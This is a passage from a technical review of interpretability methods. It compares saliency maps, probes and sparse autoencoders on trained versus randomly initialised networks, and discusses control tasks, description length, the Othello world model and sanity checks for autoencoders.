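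Other evaluations rely mainly on different tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compares saliency methods on faithfulness, stability and whether the map falls on the right object, but none of the measures in its main results randomises the weights. One measure is how far a class score drops as the highest-ranked pixels are replaced with the image's average colour. On ResNet-18, guided backpropagation had the largest drop in the main comparison, at 1.757 over the first 20% of pixels, compared with 1.226 for integrated gradients and 1.067 for random maps. Guided backpropagation therefore does well at locating pixels that affect the score despite its poor record under weight randomisation, which is the same conflict that Binder and colleagues found.

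## Probes: what can be read out of an untrained network

A probe has to be trained, whereas a saliency method computes its map directly from the network. A probe's score therefore depends on both what the network contains and what the probe can learn. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two, and some of the early evidence came from untrained networks.

### How a probe is trained and scored

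Researchers run the network on labelled examples and store the activations of one layer. They then fit a classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from these activations, while keeping the network's weights fixed. When there are more than two labels, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. Many studies instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also combine activations non-linearly. Researchers choose the probe's settings on one set of held-out examples and report its accuracy on another.

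Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten probing tasks about the properties of whole sentences. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training the probe, 10,000 for choosing its settings and 10,000 for testing it. They also tried to remove giveaways. In the task of predicting the main verb's tense, for example, no target verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can't just memorise that "walked" is past tense.

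### Untrained encoders in 2018

Conneau and colleagues probed encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. The table shows accuracy on six of the tasks for an encoder that reads the sentence in both directions with LSTMs and keeps each activation's highest value. The trained version was trained to translate English into French. The averaged word vectors use no encoder and ignore word order.

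| Task | Most common label | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0% | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 50.0% | 54.8% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
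| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 50.0% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

The tense result comes mostly from the data. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so even averaged word vectors reveal the main verb's tense. The replaced-word result is harder to explain, because the task was meant to require some grasp of meaning. Averaged word vectors barely beat guessing, but the untrained encoder did as well as the trained one. Conneau and colleagues suspect that something in the architecture helps, but they could not say what.

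The size of the gap also depended on the architecture. On the task of identifying top-level phrases, three encoders trained on translation scored between 77.6% and 81.9%. Their untrained versions scored 76.3%, 71.8% and 47.5%, so training added 5 to 30 percentage points. The untrained versions were only partly untrained, however, because they all used fastText word vectors that had already been trained on large amounts of text.

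### Less data for the probe, a wider gap

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors too. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech (45 tags) or its supertag, a more detailed label for its grammatical role (1,327 tags). They trained the probes on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. The table compares the first layer of an untrained LSTM network with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The lookup baseline gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

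| Task and probe data | Lookup | Untrained | Trained | Gap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all data | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 3.0 points |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 5.5 points |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 points |
| Supertag, all data | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 7.6 points |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 13.1 points |
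| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% | 23.0 points |

Zhang and Bowman argue that a probe on an untrained network memorises words together with their neighbours and tags. With plenty of data, the probe has already seen most of the combinations in the test sentences, but with 1% of the data many are new to it, and it does worse than the lookup baseline. Using less data gives the probe fewer words to memorise. It does not make the probe less flexible, since by Cover's counting result a linear probe can fit a larger share of the possible labellings when there are fewer examples.

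To test this explanation, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the activations for the current one. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained network. The trained networks' advantage on grammar therefore can't come from a better record of which words are nearby.

They also found that part-of-speech probes usually did better on the first layer than on the second. The untrained network had the same pattern, with 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second, so the difference alone doesn't show that a network learns to handle parts of speech in its first layer.

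### Control tasks and selectivity

The arbitrary labelling tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang call control tasks, measure memorisation directly. For parts of speech, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each distinct word, roughly in proportion to how common the real tags are. For the task of finding the word that another word depends on grammatically, they gave each distinct word one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The measure they propose is

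selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. On the first layer, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP was much better at memorising but hardly better at the real task. Reducing it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

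Their own results show that a control task cannot replace an untrained network. The table gives the linear probe's part-of-speech scores, including those for an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

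The untrained layer has a selectivity of 20.6, although it has learned nothing about how words combine. Selectivity compares two sets of labels on the same network, so it still includes whatever the data and the architecture contribute to the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if they do, the layer may not have learned to encode it.

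The two checks can be useful together. A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained layer, but its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower, which suggests that word identity is harder to read from ELMo's layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must be using something else that ELMo learned. The argument needs both figures, because a layer that merely scrambled the words would also have low control accuracy.

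Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that trains a prompt to make a language model produce the labels itself. The method scored 74.48% on arbitrary part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it look like the least selective method tested. Comparisons with random models had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to control accuracy. The network also contributes if it clearly encodes the identity of each input word.

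Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes to rule out a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from the written-out reasoning of two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The probes predict whether patching an activation into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An untrained model would not be a useful comparison here because it has no correct answers to recover.

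### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restricting probes at all. They argue that a probe should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H_q(T | R) is the average prediction error (cross-entropy) of a probe q. An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so it underestimates the information in the activations, and the best probe comes closest to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe finding information in the activations. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation,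 since learning a language includes memorising words.

They accept the argument's awkward consequence that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. If every sentence produces different activations, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. The same applies to an untrained network, because random layers almost always give different inputs different activations. With a perfect probe, the trained network, the untrained network and the plain text would all get the same score. In practice, then, a gap between their scores shows differences in how easily a limited probe can extract a property with limited data.

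Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, a word's part of speech carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Their probes reduced this to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages they tested. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, which would be impossible with perfect probes. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all 11 languages, but by 12% at most. They concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not provide one.

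### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99. Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

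The "online" version of the measure does this by sending the labels in blocks. With K possible labels, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to send the next block, train a new one on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end:

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

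The first block is 0.1% of the data, and the total sent roughly doubles at each step. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples needs fewer bits for all the later blocks. The variational version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses more bits for weights that must be specified precisely.

Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo and on a copy with trained word vectors but random layers. These are the results for the first layer, with the online description length in thousands of bits:

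| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Length, random | Length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7% | 97.8% | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 77.6% | 86.4% | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic role | 84.4% | 91.9% | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.7% | 92.9% | 65 | 51 |

They argue that description length shows differences that accuracy hides. The contrast is partly due to comparing a percentage increase in bits with a percentage-point drop in accuracy. For parts of speech, the random layers need 53% more bits, while accuracy is 2.1 points lower. But the error rate also almost doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%.

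The case for description length is stronger when accuracy puts two tasks in the wrong order. An MLP probe on ELMo's word vectors alone scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on arbitrary ones, but the real labels had the shorter description length, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

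The variational and online versions don't always agree. On the second layer, for the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational length was 56,800 bits for the trained model and 54,300 for the random one, so the trained model appeared slightly worse. The online length favored the trained model, with 55,000 bits against 65,000 for the random one.

The checks used with probes control for different sources of a score:

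| Check | Source it controls for |
|---|---|
| Less training data for the probe | Some of the memorisation by the fitted part |
| Control task | Memorisation by the fitted part |
| Word vectors or plain text without the network | What the data reveal on their own |
| Description length | The effort the fitted part needs, but not the data or the architecture |
| Untrained network | The data, the architecture and the fitted part together |

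Description length is a different way of scoring a probe, so it still needs an untrained network for comparison.

### A wide gap: the Othello network

One of the clearest separations between trained and untrained networks comes from Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and each move flips some of the opponent's discs to the mover's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

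They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. On the seventh of the eight layers, an MLP probe was wrong 1.7% of the time with the trained network and 26.2% of the time with a randomised one. Training the network removed about 94% of the probe's errors.

The probe on the untrained network had an error rate of 26.2%, much lower than the 47% from always answering "empty". The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, and a probe that used only this information and guessed the colour at random would be wrong about 23% of the time. The untrained score therefore suggests that random layers preserve which squares have been played but carry little information about each disc's current colour, which depends on all the flips.

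With linear probes, the gap was much smaller. The lowest error rate for the trained network was 20.4%, against 27.6% for the randomised one on the same layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form, but this result depended on how the squares were labelled. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that later researchers labelled the squares relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the error rate of linear probes fell below 10%.

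*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds a baseline that uses no network. It records who placed a disc on each square and when, but ignores the flips. This baseline predicted black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. In Garg's tests, a linear probe on the trained network scored only 74% with those labels, while an MLP scored 89%. With the relative labels, the linear probe scored 99%, compared with 81% for the baseline. The results with relative labels are therefore much better evidence that the network keeps track of the flips.

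### Three results tested again

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the Monte Carlo p-value to compare probes on trained language models with probes on 100 randomised copies. For sentiment, it averages BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences. A linear probe trains on 900 sentences and predicts whether the other 100 are positive or negative, and this repeats until every sentence has been tested. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies.

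The part-of-speech probes use individual words from 500 sentences. Accuracy peaks in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and these are the only layers where it stays significantly above the accuracy of the random copies. Even in these layers, BERT beats the random copies by much less than it beats a baseline that always chooses the most common tag.

In the third re-test, on place coordinates in Pythia-160m, the trained model was clearly ahead of the random layers by the end. But Garg predicted coordinates for the same worldwide set of places using only short sequences of letters in their names, and got an R² of 0.61. That is higher than the R² of about 0.45 from Pythia's embeddings, although the two studies trained and tested their probes differently. Published probes on Llama 2, a much larger family of models, reached 0.88 to 0.91, well above the spelling baseline. For places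 within New York City, spelling gave 0.33, while the probes gave 0.22 on the smaller Llama model and 0.36 on the larger, so the New York results are weak evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

Testing a probe on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on can remove such cues. Garg found that wording alone predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether statements comparing two numbers were true. But a text-only classifier trained on those statements scored 49%, no better than chance, on statements about Spanish translations, while published probes on a language model reached 97%.

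### What a missing gap means

The sentiment probes beat guessing on both the trained BERT and its random copies, so the activations of both contain information about sentiment. The test did not detect an increase in that information due to training. The same goes for the layers that failed the part-of-speech test.

The result doesn't show that training added nothing, either. A trained layer that beat 94 of the 100 random copies would still have a p-value of 0.07. The gap might also change with the number of sentences, as it did for Zhang and Bowman, or with the type of probe, as it did for Li and colleagues.

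A probe can be far less accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one, even when it tests for information the trained network needs for its own task. Conneau and colleagues trained an encoder to compress a sentence into a list of numbers from which a second network could reproduce the sentence. A probe that used these numbers to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the untrained encoder. They suggest that training made the encoder store the words in a more complex form, which their probe could not easily read.

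## Sparse autoencoders: interpretable features from random weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds recurring patterns in a network's activations without using labels, whereas a probe can only detect a property that researchers have already chosen and labelled. Researchers work out afterwards what each SAE pattern corresponds to. They usually have no list of correct answers to check the patterns against, so they judge SAEs by indirect metrics. Several of these metrics give similar scores for trained networks and networks with random weights.

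### Training a sparse autoencoder

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has activations in a layer. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and using only a few features at a time. The activations for a token are then a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of the feature. An SAE tries to recover these directions with an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations:

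z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the network's activations for one token, z lists the strengths of the latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each latent has its own direction, which is one column of W_dec. The function f sets most latents to zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, the second penalises latents for firing, and λ sets the balance between them. TopK instead keeps only the k strongest latents for each token. BatchTopK applies a similar limit to a whole batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent.

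Researchers usually measure reconstruction quality by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the average activations. They can compute both this measure and the loss on activations from any network, so they can train an SAE on a random network just as they would on a trained one.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

A large SAE has tens or hundreds of thousands of latents, far too many for people to inspect, so automatic interpretability scoring uses language models instead. One model reads passages in which a latent fired strongly, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses only that description to predict where the latent fires in a new set of passages.

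This second step has two common versions. In detection, the model judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether they fit the description. Heap and colleagues report both as AUROC, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The score therefore measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires, not whether the network had to learn anything for the latent to exist. For example, Heap and colleagues found a latent for the word "vegetables" in layer 24 of a network with entirely random weights. It had a fuzzing score of 0.96, although an ordinary text search could find the same word.

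A high score doesn't guarantee a sensible description either. Another latent in the same random network is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude", with a score of 0.946, but its published examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". Either the description is wrong or the examples show only part of what the latent responds to.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with the Step-0 checkpoint, two re-randomised models (one kept the trained embeddings) and the noise-input control. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text. By default, an SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, and only 32 latents were active for each token. They scored 100 latents per SAE.

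The trained and random models had similar interpretability scores at every size, and similar explained variance in many of the comparisons. At the three smallest sizes, interpretability fell in the later layers of both the trained and random models.

Heap and colleagues also published the scores of individual latents, drawn at random from every fourth layer of the largest model. The table shows the average scores of 16 latents for each version. Token entropy measures how widely a latent's firing is spread across tokens.

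| Version of the 6.9-billion-weight model | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Trained, with noise input | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The noise-input control scored at chance, so the scoring procedure does not give every latent a high score. But the trained model scored no higher than the random ones. The difference of 0.02 means little with 16 latents per model, because even with 100, the choice of latents could produce a difference of up to about 0.03, judging by how much these examples vary.

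Heap and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the experiment with SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, using the models with 70 million and 410 million weights. On the 1-billion-weight model, they also tried a smaller SAE, with only two latents per activation and four active latents per token. It explained clearly less variance than the larger SAEs, but its interpretability scores were close to theirs, whether the network was trained or random.

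The first version of the paper, from 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title refers to the metrics instead, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

### Single words and broader patterns

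Token entropy did separate the models. If pₜ is the share of a latent's firing that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and the value rises as its firing spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random models, because even their deep-layer latents mostly responded to individual tokens. One latent in layer 28 of the re-randomised model with trained embeddings fired on the ampersand and had a perfect fuzzing score of 1.000.

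Some latents in the trained model responded to broader patterns. One in layer 16 has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.957, and its examples are mostly numbers in European street addresses. Its description mentions only numbers used as identifiers or reference values in formal text, so even this high score doesn't fully reflect how specific the pattern is.

Entropy cannot replace the interpretability score, however. The noise-input control also has high entropy, because its latents fire on unrelated tokens. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. Among the published examples, 4 of the 16 latents from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.8, compared with none of the 48 from the other versions in the table. These cut-offs come from looking at the same examples, so a proper test would have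 to fix them in advance and apply them to new latents. Heap and colleagues describe their own entropy analysis as preliminary.

The combined measure works because it depends on abstract features, which random layers rarely provide. A random layer can preserve a token's identity, but without training, nothing leads it to represent house numbers from different addresses with a direction of their own. Averaging the interpretability scores hides this difference because a latent for one word counts as much as a latent for a more abstract pattern.

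### Why loss recovered needs a trained network

Another standard metric, loss recovered, is meaningless for a random model, as its formula shows. Let L be the model's usual prediction loss, L_SAE the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and L₀ the loss when zeros replace them. Then

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3.0. The loss rises to 10.0 when zeros replace the model's activations, but only to 3.35 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE has recovered 6.65 of the 7.0 points that the zeros added, or 95%.

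A random model has almost no loss to recover. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8, and a random model's loss will be near or above that whatever happens to its activations. If L is 10.90 and L₀ is 10.91, the denominator, L₀ − L, is 0.01. A change of 0.005 in L_SAE then moves the score by 50 percentage points, and the score can easily be negative or above 100%. A gap between the trained and random models on this metric would show only that one of them can predict text. Researchers who want a null for loss recovered have to keep the trained language model and randomise something else, such as the SAE.

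### How sparse structure survives random layers

Heap and colleagues use a toy model to explain how a random network can produce activations that suit an SAE. Suppose the input already has the structure that SAEs look for. A list of features z, most of them near zero, combines into a shorter list of numbers x through a matrix D, with a little noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

A random layer that only multiplies by a matrix W gives

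Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result has the same form as the input. Each feature in z is still present for the same inputs, and only its direction has changed, from a column of D to the corresponding column of WD. An SAE trained on the output can therefore be used to look for the same features as one trained on the input.

Real layers also have non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They built artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty and enough latents, SAEs recovered the original input features almost perfectly.

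The random network's outputs had no known true directions to compare with, so Heap and colleagues measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given level of explained variance. As a control, they used Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the structured data than the Gaussian data at the network's input, but the difference was much smaller at its output. The random network seems to have made even the Gaussian data easier to describe sparsely.

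GloVe word vectors, an older kind of embedding, showed a similar effect. They were somewhat easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching Gaussian data, though the gap was smaller than in the artificial data. Passing either the word vectors or the Gaussian data through a random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely.

A random transformer may get a good reconstruction score because its layers preserve sparse structure that was already in the tokens, or because they create sparsity of their own. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both and leave open which matters more. Latents from the noise-input control had interpretability scores at chance level, which suggests that sparsity alone does not make latents easy to describe and that the readable descriptions depend on the tokens, which random layers pass on.

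### Earlier studies that found a gap

Two earlier studies did find clear differences between SAEs on trained and random networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared a trained one-layer transformer with one with random weights. The SAE on the random network had latents for single tokens, but the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for the other latents. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the tokens alone provided.

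This result conflicts less with Heap and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Both studies found single-token latents in random networks, but Bricken and colleagues looked for more complex ones, while Heap and colleagues used an average interpretability score, which counts a latent that recognises a single word as fully interpretable. The choice of metric may not fully explain the different results, because Bricken and colleagues studied a single layer and Heap and colleagues studied several layers of much larger models.

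In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked whether SAE latents from networks that predict chess and Othello moves corresponded to facts about the board, such as which piece stood on a square. Latents from trained networks matched these facts much better than latents from networks with random weights.

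Board games suit this comparison because researchers know the correct features in advance, so a latent can't score well by matching some other pattern that is easy to describe. Many facts about the board also depend on a whole sequence of moves. Random layers may preserve which moves a player made, but the Othello probes showed that they carry little information about the result of all the flips. The gap between trained and random models is therefore likely to be wide when the target requires computation and narrow when the identity of a token is enough.

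### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the network

The SAE is itself the fitted part of these metrics, with far more weights than a linear probe. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, test how much of its score depends on what it learns. They keep the trained language model and restrict the SAE in one of three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
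- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so the directions that trigger each latent are fixed. Training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google with about 2 billion weights. Each SAE had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents, then classified 100 passages per latent by whether they activated it. Half of them did. The score is the share of passages classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

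The two further tests were sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a linear probe on that latent alone. Causal editing swaps the values of selected latents between inputs. For example, after a swap from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

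The table gives the results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents per token.

| Metric | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | no average in the text | 0.88 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
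| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The first figures in these pairs come from different designs, with 0.69 from the frozen decoder and 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues do not state which design scored 0.87, but the nearest figure in their detailed results is the soft-frozen decoder's 0.88.

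No single restricted SAE matched the fully trained one on every metric. Choosing the best of three designs separately for each metric makes the restricted SAEs look stronger than any one of them is. The frozen decoder is close on sparse probing with one latent but far behind on reconstruction and causal editing. With five latents, all three designs fall clearly behind on sparse probing.

The floor of each metric also matters. An edit that does nothing leaves both the intended fact and the others unchanged, so its causal editing score is about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. Yet its causal editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Measured from a floor of 0.5, the frozen-decoder SAE in the table achieved only about a quarter of the fully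 trained SAE's gain on causal editing, but about 87% of its gain on sparse probing with one latent.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse probing works with random directions because the dictionary is so large. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a concept by chance, and the metric uses the best one. This is a reasonable explanation for the narrow gap.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

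The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the fully trained SAE on interpretability and causal editing, so much of the argument depends on whether it counts as random. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction w₀ can be written as

w = 0.8 w₀ + 0.6 u

where u is perpendicular to w₀ and also has length 1. Squaring the two coefficients gives 0.64 and 0.36. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length is therefore free to be learned, and u can point anywhere in the other 2,303 dimensions of the layer.

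This freedom lets a latent reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, and the best of 73,728 would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the freedom is too small to matter. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a particular feature's exact direction, but a latent can be useful without an exact match.

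The learned parts can also add up across latents. Suppose 160 latents fire equally strongly and their learned parts all point the same way. Those parts sum to a length of 160 × 0.6 = 96. The random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they sum to a length of only about 0.8 × √160, or 10. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the learned parts can dominate a reconstruction even when each decoder direction is close to random.

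The interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder decides, and the encoder was free to learn in both decoder designs. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. High interpretability is thus compatible with random decoder directions, but the experiment does not show that it is compatible with random firing patterns.

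The limit of 0.8 was chosen after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of its training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had moved little. At 10%, many of the similarities to the starting directions were near 0.8. The soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE ended with an explained variance of 0.79, so it is better described as lightly trained than as random. Its results suggest that the last part of the decoder directions' movement adds little to some metrics, but they do not show what an SAE could score without learning.

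### Testing with known features

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because researchers know which features the SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

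| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| TopK | 99.9% | up to 43%, the best of the four designs |

The first two designs explained about 67% of the variance when the features were equally common and 71% when they were not. They reconstructed most of the data but missed nearly all of the features. In the more realistic setting, almost all the features they recovered were common ones.

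The fourth design, Matryoshka, trains nested dictionaries so that the first latents alone can give a rough reconstruction. When all features were equally common, it recovered only 0.03% of them, so TopK's success is an important exception. Korznikov and colleagues later ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, artificial data with more realistic relations between features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active latents, the average best similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

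Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to the simplified setting, because its frozen versions were also competitive on real activations. But TopK might also recover more features in a real model, even if the standard metrics don't reflect the difference. Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so the experiment can't establish which explanation is correct. It does show that the low recovery rates don't apply to every SAE.

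*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* narrowed its conclusion between versions. The February 2026 preprint concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It also reports that three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, whereas the preprint's abstract gave 9% for SAEs in general.

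The evidence more directly supports the narrower conclusion that a metric cannot show whether full training found better features if it scores restricted and fully trained SAEs similarly. The revised paper recommends training all three restricted designs on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and examining the gap on each metric separately.

### Metrics that fall as training continues

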